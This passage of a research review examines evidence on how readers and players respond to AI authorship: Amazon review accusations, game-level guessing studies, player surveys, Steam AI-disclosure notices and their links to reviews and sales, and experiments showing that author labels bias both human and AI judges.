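In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers, mostly non-fiction. Only 4.4% alleged that AI had written the book, but the share was 35.1% for books about generative AI. Two reviewers made impossible accusations, about books published before ChatGPT existed. Suspicious reviewers complained more than other critics about shallow content and poor presentation, so "AI-generated" may often just mean "generic".

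Bestsellers with at least one accusation of AI authorship ranked no lower than the others, with a median position of 5.5 in their category compared with 7.0 (*p* = 0.60). But Dibia sampled only from bestseller lists, which would leave out any book whose sales such an accusation had ruined. The comparison therefore shows that some books sell well despite an accusation, but it can't show how often an accusation ruins sales.

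*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) studies people who ask chatbots for stories, and finds that they want generic forms, repetition, instant delivery and unusual combinations of story elements. An AI can supply most of these more readily than a human author can. Because these readers chose AI fiction, a label could not surprise them. They are nearly the opposite of the participants in label-swap experiments, who came to read a story and found it labelled as AI-written.

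## 2025–2026: players guessing whether AI made what they play

Players seldom see an author line, so their beliefs about who made a game are usually guesses. In *Playing the Imitation Game*, Bazzaz and Cooper (2026) asked players to guess whether AI had made individual game levels, and compared the guesses with how much the players had enjoyed the levels. They used two old games. In Super Mario Bros., the player runs and jumps towards an exit on the far right while avoiding enemies. In Sokoban, a puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares.

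Bazzaz and Cooper gathered 15 levels by people and 15 by AI for each game. The human Mario levels were the originals, and the human Sokoban levels were drawn at random from a collection of 1,150. The AI levels came from six published generators dating from 2017 to 2023. Only two used language models. The others worked from rules about what a valid level looks like or had learned level-building by trial and error. Bazzaz and Cooper removed any AI levels that a player couldn't finish or that had visible flaws, such as half a pipe, then drew at random from what remained of each generator's output.

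The 142 people in the United States who finished the study, all recruited through Prolific, each got six of the 60 levels. They played half of the levels for 42 seconds or less. After each level, players guessed whether it was AI-generated or human-designed and said how confident they were. They then rated it from 1 to 5 on five statements, such as "It was fun to play", and explained their guess.

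Players guessed correctly 53% of the time (430 of 812 guesses, after the researchers evened out the numbers of human and AI levels). That is not significantly better than chance (*p* = 0.099), though the data also fit a slight real ability, up to about 56%. The paper gives error rates of 26.6% for mistaking human levels for AI and 26.3% for mistaking AI levels for human. These add up to the share of correct guesses, not wrong ones, so the paper probably mislabelled them.

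Players' confidence did not predict their accuracy (*p* = 0.51). Frequent players were more confident, but people who rarely played guessed more accurately than those who played weekly or daily. That difference in accuracy is shaky because the analysis treats each person's six guesses as if they came from six different people. Nearly everyone had played Mario before, but that didn't help them guess.

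By contrast, the ratings differed a good deal depending on who players believed had made the level. The last column is calculated from the published averages and spreads.

| Statement, rated 1 to 5 | Believed AI | Believed human | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fun to play | 2.92 | 3.72 | 0.63 |
| Well-designed layout | 2.70 | 3.57 | 0.72 |
| Frustrating | 3.60 | 2.84 | 0.54 |
| Very challenging | 3.88 | 3.65 | 0.18 |
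| Surprising | 2.65 | 2.62 | 0.02 |

Who actually made the level mattered much less than who players believed had made it. In the statistical model for fun, believing that a person made the level multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 4.7, while a person actually having made it multiplied them by about 1.3, which was not significant (*p* = 0.18). The confidence interval for the second figure runs from slightly below 1 to nearly 2, so the study doesn't establish that the AI levels were as much fun as the human ones.

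It also concerns generators that are now old. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2 produced the first version of a first-person shooter from one prompt in about eight hours. Players' reactions to levels they think are AI-made may change more slowly than the levels do.

### Frustration as a clue

The paper's subtitle, *How Perceived Generated Content Shapes Player Experience*, suggests that believing a level is AI-made makes it less fun. But the averages could look the same if having less fun made players more likely to believe a level was AI-made.

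Suppose 100 people play one level, and their enjoyment doesn't depend on who made it. Fifty have a good time and rate the fun at 4.3. The other fifty get stuck and rate it at 2.3. If 35 of the people who got stuck guess that an AI made the level, 35 of those who had a good time guess that a person did, and the rest of each group guess the opposite, the average rating is 2.9 among people who guessed AI and 3.7 among people who guessed human. Those are almost exactly the averages in the table, but in this example the gap exists only because people's enjoyment affected their guesses.

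When players explained their guesses, many pointed to enjoyment, boredom or frustration. One wrote that "an AI doesn't really care if a human is frustrated". Others took frustration as a sign of a human designer, since people can build a level to annoy someone. One Mario level placed an enemy right beside the starting point. One player concluded that "No human would ever program a game in this manner", while another thought somebody had made the level to troll people, which seemed very human. On average, though, players were more likely to guess "AI" when they had a bad time.

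Bazzaz and Cooper's model deals with part of the problem by accounting for the real maker, the game, how generously each player rates, and differences in quality between levels. This makes it less likely that the rating gap arises only because players give bad levels low ratings and also blame them on AI. But the model can't account for what happened to one player on one level, such as whether they died six times at the first gap or cleared it straight away.

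The researchers acknowledge in their limitations that suspecting AI may make players look for flaws and that a frustrating level may make them suspect AI. They call for experiments that control what players are told. Elsewhere they are less careful. They write that the negative bias appeared without any priming and that players' own guesses can be as powerful as labels, which assumes that suspecting AI caused the negative reactions.

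The order of the questions is another problem. Players guessed "AI" or "human" before they rated the level, so anyone who wanted to look consistent had a reason to rate an "AI" level lower. From the second level on, they also knew the question was coming and could look for evidence as they played. Appel and colleagues asked readers about AI only after the story ratings, and found a correlation of −0.18 between suspecting that a program wrote the story and being absorbed in it. The gap in fun among the Mario and Sokoban players is equivalent to a correlation of about −0.30. Games differ from stories in many ways, so question order can't explain all of the difference, but having half the players rate the level first would have shown how much it mattered.

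The gap of 0.63 in fun is suspiciously large. In the sixteen experiments by Raj and colleagues, a randomly assigned AI credit lowered ratings of stories by about 0.24 standard deviations, less than half as much. Believing that AI made a level may lower ratings more than believing that it wrote a story, but it seems likelier that a fair part of the gap comes from players judging who made a level by how fun it was.

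Bazzaz and Cooper's data could help answer this, because they also collected opinions of generative AI in games, though only from players who said they felt differently about it than about procedural generation. If believing that AI made a level spoils the fun, the gap in ratings between levels players believed were made by AI and levels they believed were made by humans should be widest among people who dislike AI and small among people who don't mind it. The researchers didn't test this, because they put belief and attitude into separate models. They report that people with a better opinion of generative AI found the levels more fun overall (*p* = 0.001) and better designed (*p* = 0.017). That could reflect bias, or those people could be easier to please.

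A label-swap experiment on game levels, like the one Todasco and Cesare ran on very short stories, would be far more informative, because a player's frustration couldn't affect whether they were in the AI group. Researchers could also test the reverse, whether frustration leads players to suspect AI, by randomly giving some players a slightly harder version of a level, say with a wider first gap, and checking whether more of them guessed "AI".

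Both effects may well exist, and a studio's response should depend on which is larger. If believing that AI made the level spoils the fun, it would help to show players that a person designed it, but if frustration prompts the belief, the studio should fix the first jump.

### A text game rewritten by GPT-4o

Mario levels contain no prose, so they can't show how players respond to AI writing. In 2025, Doukeris, Preuss and Barbero studied this in *Once Upon a Time There Was a LLM*, using *Beneath Floes*, a browser game by Kevin Snow in which the player reads a story and makes choices. They had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) rewrite each paragraph and put the results into a copy of the game. Ten people played the two versions side by side, and each version had a neutral name.

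Eight of the ten players preferred the rewrite, and six correctly identified the AI version. With only ten players, neither result is strong evidence. If players had no real preference, a split at least as lopsided as eight to two would still occur about one time in nine. The share of all players who would prefer the rewrite could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. If all ten had guessed at random which version came from AI, six or more would have been right about 38% of the time.

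A larger sample would fix only part of this, since everyone read one game by one writer. GPT-4o was also given Snow's plot, characters and choices, so the study compared two ways of phrasing the same story. The University of Florida script study had a similar limit, but there people polished a plot by ChatGPT.

One result goes against the pattern in the Mario levels. Eight of the ten people preferred the rewrite and six thought it was the AI's, so at least four must have preferred the version they believed AI had written. Doukeris and colleagues think younger players were more likely to do this, but ten people are too few to say much about younger players in general.

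In the second experiment, 43 people judged five versions of one paragraph. One was Snow's original, and the other four were GPT-4o rewrites, each made with a different instruction.

| Version | Share who thought a person wrote it |
|---|---|
| Snow's original | 65.7% |
| As simple as possible | 62.8% |
| Impossible to recognise as AI | 62.1% |
| Plain rewrite | 45% |
| As realistic as possible | 40% |

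Several of these percentages can't come from 43 answers, which suggests that some people skipped questions. The margin around each is at least 14 points either way, so the top three are indistinguishable and the bottom two may not really be lower. Doukeris and colleagues suspect that readers take complicated prose as a sign of AI, which would explain why asking for simple wording worked so well. Across the five paragraphs, rated complexity and the number of "AI" guesses correlated at 0.69. With five paragraphs, a correlation that strong arises by chance about one time in five.

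Readers liked Snow's original paragraph least of the five, even though they credited it to a person more often than any of the others. However, the researchers showed the paragraphs in a fixed order, and they suggest that readers may have disliked Snow's style.

### What players say about AI in general

Players can be much harsher about AI in games when they are asked with no game in front of them. Quantic Foundry (2025), a company that studies what motivates players, surveyed 1,799 people between October and December 2025. It found that 85% had a negative attitude towards generative AI in games, and 63% chose the most negative answer. By comparison, 79% responded negatively to blockchain-based games in the company's 2024 survey.

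The respondents had just completed the company's free profile of their gaming motivations and then chosen to answer more questions, so they were probably keener on games and on giving opinions about them than most players. That could inflate the 85%, but it probably doesn't account for the whole majority.

Players whose profiles showed more interest in story had a slightly more negative attitude to AI. The correlation was −0.12, so interest in story explains between 1% and 2% of the differences in attitude. Interest in design, which includes customisation, had the same correlation. Players who like gaining levels and better gear were slightly less negative (0.15). The true correlations may be somewhat stronger, because 63% of people chose the bottom answer and the scale can't separate those who dislike AI from those who loathe it. But the dislike is clearly not confined to people who play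 for the story.

Attitudes depended more on what the AI does. Respondents were most negative about AI art, music and dialogue. For AI that adjusts difficulty to the player, 26% were positive and 24% were neutral. Half disliked the idea, even though players in the 2015 experiments felt more immersed when they merely believed a game had this kind of AI.

Quantic Foundry also reports that attitudes have worsened quickly. In 2024, 46% of respondents were negative about "AI-generated quests/dialogue", compared with 77% and 83% for the corresponding uses in late 2025. Some of that rise may come from changes in the questions, because the 2024 survey listed AI as one game feature among many, while the later one asked specifically about AI and split the old item in two. However, a rise of more than 30 points is probably too large for wording alone to explain.

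A 2026 survey from China, *It depends on where AI is used*, found much friendlier attitudes toward AI. The 310 players, recruited through Chinese social media, wrote about eight uses of AI in their own words. For story and quest generation, 37.6% of the usable answers mentioned more personal or richer content and 36.7% mentioned novelty. Only 9.8% complained of a lack of creativity or emotion, and 9.0% of chaotic or poor storytelling. Answers about AI-generated art were less favourable. The most common benefit mentioned was that it helped developers (35.2%), and the objections included low creativity (15.3%), a lack of authenticity or emotion (12.7%) and a lack of empathy with the creator (10.6%).

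These percentages count the reasons people gave, not how many people support AI. The researchers removed 624 answers that were blank or stated only acceptance or rejection, and they make no claim about how common each view is among players. Even so, the difference from Quantic Foundry's results is striking, because the Chinese respondents averaged about 22 years old, and in Quantic Foundry's survey the young were the most hostile. Only 3% of its 13- to 17-year-olds and 7% of its 18- to 24-year-olds viewed AI in games positively, compared with 22% of those aged 45 or over. The country and the question asked probably both matter. Asking people to discuss intelligent characters or personalised quests encourages them to imagine a better game, whereas "generative AI in games" may bring to mind job losses and copied art.

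Players in Bazzaz and Cooper's study also viewed generative AI less favorably than procedural generation. The researchers overstate how certain this is. Their reported test statistic is larger than one answer from each of 142 people could produce, so they seem to have counted each person's opinion several times, probably once per level. They also recorded anyone who saw no difference between the two as neutral, including people who may have disliked both. The preference for procedural generation is still plausible. In their study of Steam reviews, Bazzaz and Cooper point out that players experience procedural generation by playing, as new maps and surprises, but mostly encounter generative AI through a notice or by spotting it in a game's art.

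A player's attitude toward AI can affect a session only if the player thinks AI is involved. Players who hate generative AI may have enjoyed an AI-made Mario level because they couldn't tell that AI had made it. People can also hold a strong view without acting on it. Abel and Johnson found that readers who said they would pay more for a human's story bid about the same for an AI's. So we can't use an 85% disapproval rate to predict how much an AI notice will reduce players' enjoyment of a game.

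### Notices assigned at random

To measure that, researchers would have to tell a random half of a story game's players that AI wrote the story, then compare the two groups' immersion or ratings of the narrative. No published experiment seems to have done exactly this. The nearest is the 2025 dialogue study by Sridharan and colleagues, whose players preferred the narrative when they believed a human had written it. That fits the results for short stories, but one study of one dialogue system can't establish how large the effect is or whether it extends to other games.

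Other experiments test related questions. *Evaluating the impact of procedurally generated content on game immersion* had people play two versions of a game that differed only in whether a designer or a program had made the levels, so it tested the effect of the source, not the label. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) varied what people learned about the skill of an AI opponent in the strategy game StarCraft II. It measured trust and fairness among 32 human participants, who ranged from beginners to experts. Knowing that an opponent is superhuman affects whether a match seems worth playing, which has little to do with who wrote a story.

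Store notices about AI are real disclosures, but they aren't assigned to games at random. Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026) found more criticism of AI in the negative reviews of games that carry a notice. They call their study, *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, exploratory.

The missing experiment would be simple to run with a text game such as *Beneath Floes*, because players can finish it in a browser and researchers can keep every word the same. A good design would compare three conditions, "AI wrote this story," "AI adapts this story to you," and no notice, since the 2015 results suggest that promising adaptation could raise immersion even if crediting an AI author lowers it.

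Such a study would also need far more players than game researchers usually recruit. If an AI credit lowered ratings by 0.24 standard deviations, as it did for short stories, detecting the drop would take about 270 players per group. The larger of the two 2015 experiments had 40 players in total. With three groups and 20 minutes of play per person, the study would require about 270 hours of play.

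## 2024–2026: AI notices on Steam, reviews and sales

Valve, the company that runs Steam, announced its AI disclosure rule on 10 January 2024, according to the law firm Wiggin's note *Valve announces AI policy*. The rule required developers to disclose their use of AI, but it also let more games onto Steam. Valve said it would now be able to release "the vast majority of games that use" AI, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Valve updates its Steam policy on AI*.

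### What developers have to report

Before a game goes on sale on Steam, its developer fills in Valve's *Content Survey*, which has a section on generative AI. The survey divides AI content into two kinds. Pre-generated content is anything the developer made with the help of AI tools during development, including art, code and sound. Live-generated content is anything AI tools create while the game is running, such as the replies of a character that runs on a language model.

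Whether AI content is made before release or generated live during play, the developer promises that the game contains nothing illegal or infringing and matches its marketing. Valve checks pre-generated content before release, as it does content made without AI. It can't check live-generated content in advance, so developers must also describe the guardrails that keep the AI from producing illegal material. Valve doesn't currently accept adults-only sexual content generated live.

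The 2024 wording put a programmer who used an AI coding assistant in the same category as a studio that generated its whole script. In January 2026 Valve narrowed the question to content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players", such as artwork, sound, narrative and translation, according to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*. Efficiency gains from AI tools are no longer the focus. GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact* reports that developers still have to answer yes or no for the game and its store page, and write a statement for shoppers.

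A notice from 2025 could therefore mean less than one from 2026, and the largest studies of reviews and sales mostly cover games released before the change. Developers don't always apply the new wording as expected. *'Tomb Raider' Remake Developed Using Some AI* describes a remake that carries a notice even though its developer calls the final content "human-crafted".

Zhang, whose work Bazzaz and Cooper summarise, analysed 584 of these statements from games released in 2024, using software to group them by topic and then reading a selection closely. Developers most often mentioned voices, visual assets, translation and help with the development process. The statements range from a single vague phrase to a detailed account of the developer's reasons, because Valve sets no standard for how specific they must be.

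*Three years of AI on Steam*, by the pseudonymous analyst fragwyz, found that the wording of an AI notice is also associated with a game's success. The study covered the store pages of 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026, and compared the notices of 138 games that had at least 1,000 reviews with those of 400 that had fewer than 50. The typical notice was 22 words long in the first group and 13 in the second. The successful games were three times as likely to mention AI voices (24% against 8%), while the unsuccessful ones more often mentioned AI images (72% against 57%). This doesn't show that longer notices sell games, since a studio that can afford to word its notice carefully can usually afford other things that help sales.

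By mid-2026, about one in three new games on Steam carried a notice.

### Half a million reviews

A Steam review is a thumbs up or a thumbs down, usually with a comment. In the reviews that Bazzaz and Cooper collected, players recommended games with an AI notice 68.4% of the time and games tagged for procedural generation 86.3% of the time. A language model that labels text as positive or negative rated 53% of the comments on AI-notice games as positive, compared with 69% for procedural games.

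Reviewers who mentioned AI recommended the game only 49.5% of the time, but they wrote just 7,834 reviews, or 4.7% of those for games with AI notices. Leaving them out would raise the recommendation rate for these games from 68.4% to about 69.3%, so open complaints about AI explain roughly one point of the 17.9-point gap. The other 17 points come from people who disliked the AI without mentioning it, or who disliked the game for some other reason. Even one point may be an overestimate, because "AI" in game reviews has long meant the computer-controlled opponents. If Bazzaz and Cooper found these reviews by searching for "ai", as they did for their close reading, some may be complaints about stupid enemies.

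The size of the gap depends heavily on which reviews are compared.

| Reviews included | Procedural games, % recommended | AI-notice games, % recommended | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86.3 | 68.4 | 17.9 |
| Paid games | 86.9 | 78.9 | 8.0 |
| Free games | 83.1 | 50.1 | 33.0 |
| Early Access | 85.8 | 77.8 | 8.0 |
| Full releases | 86.8 | 65.7 | 21.1 |
| Reviewer had played two hours or more | 91.0 | 79.5 | 11.5 |
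| Genre listed as "Free-To-Play" | 73.1 | 74.5 | −1.4 |

The two rows on free games seem to contradict each other. AI-notice games do far worse than procedural games in one and slightly better in the other. Bazzaz and Cooper don't reconcile them, but both could be correct. Their genre percentages add up to 100, so they seem to have given each game a single genre. If so, a free shooter filed under Action would count in the price comparison but not in the "Free-To-Play" row. Action also has the largest gap of any genre (87.8% against 60.3%), which a few unpopular free action games with many reviews would produce.

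The headline gap depends heavily on free games. Only 22% of the games with AI notices are free, but the published rates imply that they received more than a third of those games' reviews. Among paid games alone, the gap is less than half as large. To check whether a few heavily reviewed games were responsible, Bazzaz and Cooper averaged each game's reviews first. The gap was still statistically significant, but they don't report its size.

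Their regression, which holds price, Early Access status and playtime constant, gives an odds ratio of 0.63 for AI-notice games. Paid procedural games receive about 6.6 thumbs up for every thumbs down. Multiplying those odds by 0.63 gives about 4.2, which lowers the recommendation rate from 86.9% to about 81%. The 0.63 appears to apply only to paid games, because the model has a separate term (0.36) for how much worse AI-notice games do when they are free. The unadjusted odds ratio for paid games is 0.56, so the controls removed only a small part of the difference.

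The confidence interval, 0.62 to 0.64, is much too narrow. It seems to have been calculated as if each review were independent, but hundreds of people reviewing the same bad game are all reacting to the same flaws.

Controlling for playtime can also hide part of players' reaction to AI. Someone who quits after twenty minutes in disgust at AI art has a short playtime because of the AI. Reviewers of AI-notice games had typically played for about two and a half hours, and reviewers of procedural games for more than six. Bazzaz and Cooper suggest that many players reject AI games within Steam's two-hour refund window. But players also abandon dull or broken games quickly.

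The gap is smaller for Early Access games, and some reviewers said they assumed that AI art in an unfinished game was a placeholder. But most Early Access games are paid, and the gap is also smaller for paid games, which may explain part of the difference.

Adventure games, which often depend on their story, had a gap of only 2.3 points. This is surprising because players in the surveys objected strongly to AI dialogue. It is also hard to interpret because the comparison is with procedural adventure games, which may be an acquired taste.

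Using procedural games as the baseline probably widens the gap. A game needs enough interested players to get the procedural tag, and many of those players look for procedural generation, but a game gets an AI notice no matter how few people play it.

### Reasons for a thumbs down

To find out why players objected, Bazzaz, Cooper and their colleagues read 600 reviews that mentioned AI. They used only the most upvoted one for each game and made 70% of the sample negative, since negative reviews tend to give more detail. The themes they found therefore show what kinds of reasons players have, but not how common each one is.

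Reviewers complained mainly about poor quality. They pointed to extra fingers, robotic voices and uncorrected translations, which they took as proof that the developer didn't care. Players who had spotted one AI picture began to suspect the music and script too. Some resented paying for AI content, and a few blamed bugs on AI-written code.

Other reviewers objected on principle. One called a game "so close to being a perfect 100/100" but couldn't recommend it because AI had made some of the set dressing. Another gave a thumbs down to a free game that was "reasonably fun", to discourage bigger publishers from replacing artists. These reviewers were voting about the industry, so their votes are a poor guide to how much they enjoyed the game. But such votes probably account for little of the overall gap, because the gap in the tone of comments (16.0 points) is nearly as large as the gap in votes.

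The researchers found it hardest to tell these two complaints apart. A reviewer who writes only "AI slop" may mean that the art is ugly or that no AI art is acceptable. A developer could address the first complaint by hiring someone to redraw badly drawn hands, but that wouldn't address the second.

A third group of reviewers liked the AI. One approved of a developer who had used it to sharpen the original artwork. Another praised a storytelling game in which an AI plays an arrogant king who mocks the player's efforts, and another "loved" talking with AI characters. AI characters like these let players do things a fixed script couldn't, which fits the earlier finding that a promise of responsive AI can raise immersion. Developers who build a game around AI dialogue may also be unusually interested in making it good.

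Some reviewers were angrier about the notice than about the AI. They compared developers' statements with what they saw in the game and looked up old versions of store pages in a web archive. One developer claimed to have used AI only for inspiration, and a reviewer replied by pointing to hands with three fingers. A Steam group called AI Check 2 checks disclosures systematically, marking games as "Not-Recommended" if they hide or misdescribe their AI use and as "Informational" if they disclose it properly.

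Finally, a few reviewers complained that developers had *not* used AI. One thought a developer could have fixed every bad translation in two hours.

### The games in the control group

Wiesinger and colleagues compared games that had an AI notice with games that had none, a more natural baseline than procedural games. They drew the games without a notice from the same ten Steam categories, such as Simulation and Indie, and included only those with between 30 and 5,000 reviews. Their main analysis kept games with at least 30 negative reviews, which left 70 games with a notice and only 19 without.

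They then searched the negative reviews for words they associated with AI, including direct references such as "ChatGPT", copyright terms such as "stolen", and general insults such as "lazy" and "soulless". These words appeared at a rate of 22.26% in negative reviews of games with AI notices and 17.20% in negative reviews of the others.

Wiesinger and colleagues tested how much that gap depended on the particular games included by redrawing both lists at random 10,000 times, with some games repeated and others left out, and recalculating the gap each time. The middle 95% of the results ran from −2.97 to 12.90 points. The data are therefore consistent with AI-notice games drawing much more AI-related criticism than the other games, the same amount, or slightly less.

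Redrawing whole games was the right choice, because people who review the same game tend to complain about the same things. The 936 negative reviews without a notice are therefore closer to 19 independent observations than to 936. With an interval this wide, a gap would have had to reach about eight points to be significant, and a study of this size would miss a true gap of five points about three times in four. The gap also depended on which games were included. It was 6.2 points when the researchers included games with as few as 10 negative reviews, and 2.2 points when they required at least 50.

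Wiesinger and colleagues acknowledge that the difference isn't statistically significant, though they report the association in their abstract without that caveat. The gap is wider (24.31% versus 14.35%) when they count reviews containing at least one of the words, but they publish no interval for it.

More data would give a more precise estimate of the gap but wouldn't settle what it means. Players call all sorts of bad games lazy. A notice also gives critics a word to use, so a player who hates a game's art might call it "AI slop" instead of "ugly" without disliking the game any more.

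The control games also seem to have been unusually well liked. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) reuses game lists that appear to come from Wiesinger and colleagues' public files. Among games with at least ten reviews, the median game with an AI notice had 85.9% positive reviews, compared with 97.8% for games without one. Every game without a notice was above 80%. Ordinary games don't do that well, and the paper concludes that the 11.9-point gap can't be read as an effect of disclosure or of quality. Its first author co-founded a company that offers AI planning tools to developers, and so has an interest in explaining the gap away, but the control group's ratings support the conclusion on their own.

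This may also be why only 19 control games had enough negative reviews for the main analysis. A game with 97.8% positive reviews needs roughly 1,360 reviews to have 30 negative ones.

The same paper includes 71 games that came out before 2024 and added an AI notice later. Their median rating was 84.6% positive, about the same as for games that launched with a notice. If the notices were the reason for lower ratings, the older games should have done better, because their first buyers reviewed them before Steam had AI notices. This only hints that the notices weren't the reason, since nobody has separated the reviews written before each notice appeared from those written after it.

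### Reviews as a stand-in for sales

A notice might affect sales more than ratings, because the people who most dislike AI can read it and buy something else. They don't write reviews, so the remaining reviewers are people who accepted the notice or didn't see it. Comparing ratings could therefore miss much of the harm to sales.

Game Oracle, a company that analyses the Steam market, tried to measure the effect on sales. Only developers and Valve know sales figures, so Burton (2025), in *AI in Games*, counted the reviews each game received in its first month. He asked how many more or fewer reviews a game would get if its developer used AI. His sample covered 9,879 paid games released between January and October 2025, of which 17.9% disclosed AI use.

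A typical game with an AI notice got four reviews in its first month, compared with seven for a typical game without one, according to Notebookcheck's *Study suggests AI is hurting video game sales*. Of the games with a notice, 19.8% got none, compared with 15.2% of the others. Among games with at least 100 reviews, ratings averaged 84.6% with a notice and 88.3% without. This 3.7-point gap is less than half the gap Bazzaz and Cooper found for paid games, perhaps because Burton compared games with a notice to all other paid games, not only procedural ones.

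Burton then drew a diagram of the factors he thought might influence both AI use and reviews, and adjusted for those he could measure, including publisher backing, developer experience, genre and release date. After adjustment, games with AI notices had 52.6% fewer reviews than comparable games without them.

Analysts estimate a game's sales by multiplying its number of reviews by a fixed number. fragwyz uses 30, so four reviews would mean about 120 copies sold and seven would mean about 210. The method assumes that buyers of games with AI notices are as likely to write a review as other buyers. It would overstate the sales of AI games if the notice provokes angry reviews, and understate them if the notice mostly puts off keen players who review everything. A 53% drop in reviews could therefore mean a somewhat larger or smaller drop in sales.

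A bigger concern is that the two groups may differ in other ways. PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam* quotes Burton's estimate that an unmeasured factor could explain away the penalty only if it nearly tripled the odds of using AI and also reduced reviews by 22%. As reported, this can't be right, because even if every AI-notice game had such a factor and no other game did, the AI-notice games would have 22% fewer reviews, not 53% fewer. To explain the whole drop, a factor would have to cut reviews by at least 53%. The estimate may be for a factor that would make the result statistically insignificant, which would take a smaller effect.

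Differences in budget could easily explain the gap. A studio that can't pay an artist is more likely to use AI images, and also less likely to pay for marketing, testing or another six months of work. Game sales are so unequal, with the top 1% of titles taking about 94% of estimated revenue in fragwyz's data, that a twofold difference between a well-funded game and a poorly funded one would not be surprising. Burton's controls for publisher and experience account for some of this, but two first-time developers without a publisher can still have very different budgets.

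The effect of visible flaws is even harder to separate from the effect of the notice. A game with six-fingered hands in its screenshots will probably have a notice, but shoppers may leave because of the hands without reading it. Some games also use AI without disclosing it, which puts them in the comparison group and makes any true difference look smaller.

Tech4Gamers' *AI Use In Games Leads To 40-60% Drop In Sales, Study Reveals* quotes Burton's claim that AI made no difference to weak games, while sales of games from strong studios fell by 40% to 60%. Fans may well expect more of an established studio, but the method could hardly have detected a penalty for a game that would have got only four reviews anyway.

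fragwyz's larger dataset gives a similar figure. Comparing games released in the same month, fragwyz found that AI-notice games reached 100 reviews at about 55% of the rate of other games, and the ratio hadn't improved in two years. Since fragwyz adjusted for release date and little else, this is the same pattern in more games and not independent evidence of its cause. Nor is a notice fatal. Twelve games with one had earned at least $10 million each by late 2025, according to GamesRadar+'s *Steam games that openly use generative AI earned $660 million this year*.

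### Comparing the same game with and without a notice

Valve could test whether the AI notice affects sales by showing it prominently to a random half of the visitors to a game's store page and less prominently to the rest. Both groups would see the same screenshots and price, so any difference in purchases would come from the notice. Neither group would be denied information that buyers are entitled to. If 2% of visitors normally bought the game, detecting a halving of purchases would take roughly 2,500 visitors in each group, while detecting a 10% drop in purchases would take about 75,000.

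Outsiders can't run that experiment, but they could study games that added a notice after release. In fragwyz's data, 22% of the AI-notice games with significant revenue had done so, one of them 20 months after release, and the additions clustered around Valve's policy change in January 2026. Most of these games presumably stayed the same on the day the notice appeared. A researcher could compare their reviews in the weeks before and after the notice with those of similar games that never added one, which would also account for the usual decline in sales as a game ages.

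The clustering is useful because Valve, not the developer, chose the date. Researchers would need to exclude cases where a developer added a notice after players found AI art, because that developer was also dealing with a scandal. The dates come from archived store pages, which can be weeks apart. The method covers only games that had already sold well, so it would provide little evidence about a small game's first month, when a notice might do the most harm.

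Nintendo, PlayStation, Xbox, Epic and GOG have no clear AI notices, according to Stuff's *Are video game developers using AI* (2026), so the same game can be sold with a notice on Steam and without one elsewhere. If notices deter buyers, games that carry them should sell fewer copies on Steam relative to PlayStation than other games do. This comparison largely controls for a game's budget, its story and any visible flaws in its AI art, because these are the same in both shops. It doesn't control for differences between customers, and PC players may object to AI more than console players do. Publishers would also have to share sales figures that they normally keep private.

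## Whether preferring human authors is a bias

A reader who rates a story lower because an AI supposedly wrote it may be misjudging the story. Expecting a machine can distort the reader's judgment, so that the plot seems more predictable or the dialogue stiffer than it would under a person's name. Or the reader may judge the text accurately and still prefer a human author, much as a collector who can't tell a painting from a perfect copy still wants the painting. Most of the experiments on stories can't separate distortion from preference, because they ask for a rating and either one would lower it.

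### The same anecdote in thirty styles

An experiment from 2025 comes closer, because it asked people which text did a particular job better. Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one anecdote in ninety-nine styles. For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took thirty of these versions from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest version in the same thirty styles. They then showed 556 people on Prolific five pairs each and asked which version better captured the style. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

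| Share choosing GPT-4's version | No labels | Correct labels | Labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

When the labels were swapped instead of correct, people's choices shifted by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3, both towards the text labelled as human. Someone who prefers human authors has no obvious reason to judge differently whether a passage sounds Cockney, so the shift looks like distortion.

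There are reasons to discount the figure for people, though. The human label named Queneau and his translator, while the AI label said "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", so some of the 13.7 points may be a response to a literary name. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with plainer labels and found similar gaps, but they used only AI judges in the repeat. People in the labelled groups also saw both labels side by side, which makes the purpose of the study easy to guess. Because swapping changes both labels, the gap combines any penalty for the AI label with any bonus for the human one.

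A defender of the readers could add that style depends partly on who is speaking, and that there is no correct answer for the label to pull people away from. But one of the thirty exercises has a correct answer. It is a lipogram, a text that leaves out a letter, in this case "e". Wright's version never uses the letter, and GPT-4's uses it nine times. With correct labels, 12 of 31 people chose GPT-4's version. When it was labeled as human-written, 6 of 33 did. That drop could be chance, but the number should have risen if the label had hidden the nine mistakes from people. Among the AI judges it did rise, from 11 of 38 to 23 of 36. GPT-4o Mini described GPT-4's version as "effectively omitting the letter 'e' throughout the narrative".

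*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that a label can make people misreport something checkable, in this case how logical an argument is. In the study, 505 Americans read a short introduction to logical fallacies, then rated how logical 32 comments on news articles were, from 1 to 5. Half the comments were fallacious, such as one that defended a fear of snakes by saying it was traditional. Each participant saw the same kind of author label on every comment. Fallacious comments averaged 3.35 under a human label and 2.53 under an AI label, while sound comments scored about the same under both.

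People may charitably fill in a missing step when reading another person's comment, but that still gives the wrong answer to the question asked. People who saw no label rated the fallacious comments at 2.40, about as strictly as people who saw the AI label, so the "human" label made readers more lenient. Li and colleagues found the opposite with essays and stories in 2024, when naming a human author changed nothing and disclosing AI lowered scores. Readers may now suspect AI in unlabelled comments, or they may always have trusted news comments less than stories.

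So labels can distort people's judgment, at least of arguments. For fiction the evidence is thinner.

### When an AI model does the scoring

In 2026, leading economics journals adopted an AI tool to check the technical quality of submissions, and researchers routinely use models instead of human readers to score writing. A preference for human authors doesn't justify biased results in these uses. Someone who asks a model which passage better fits a style is asking about the passages, so an answer that changes with the author label is an error.

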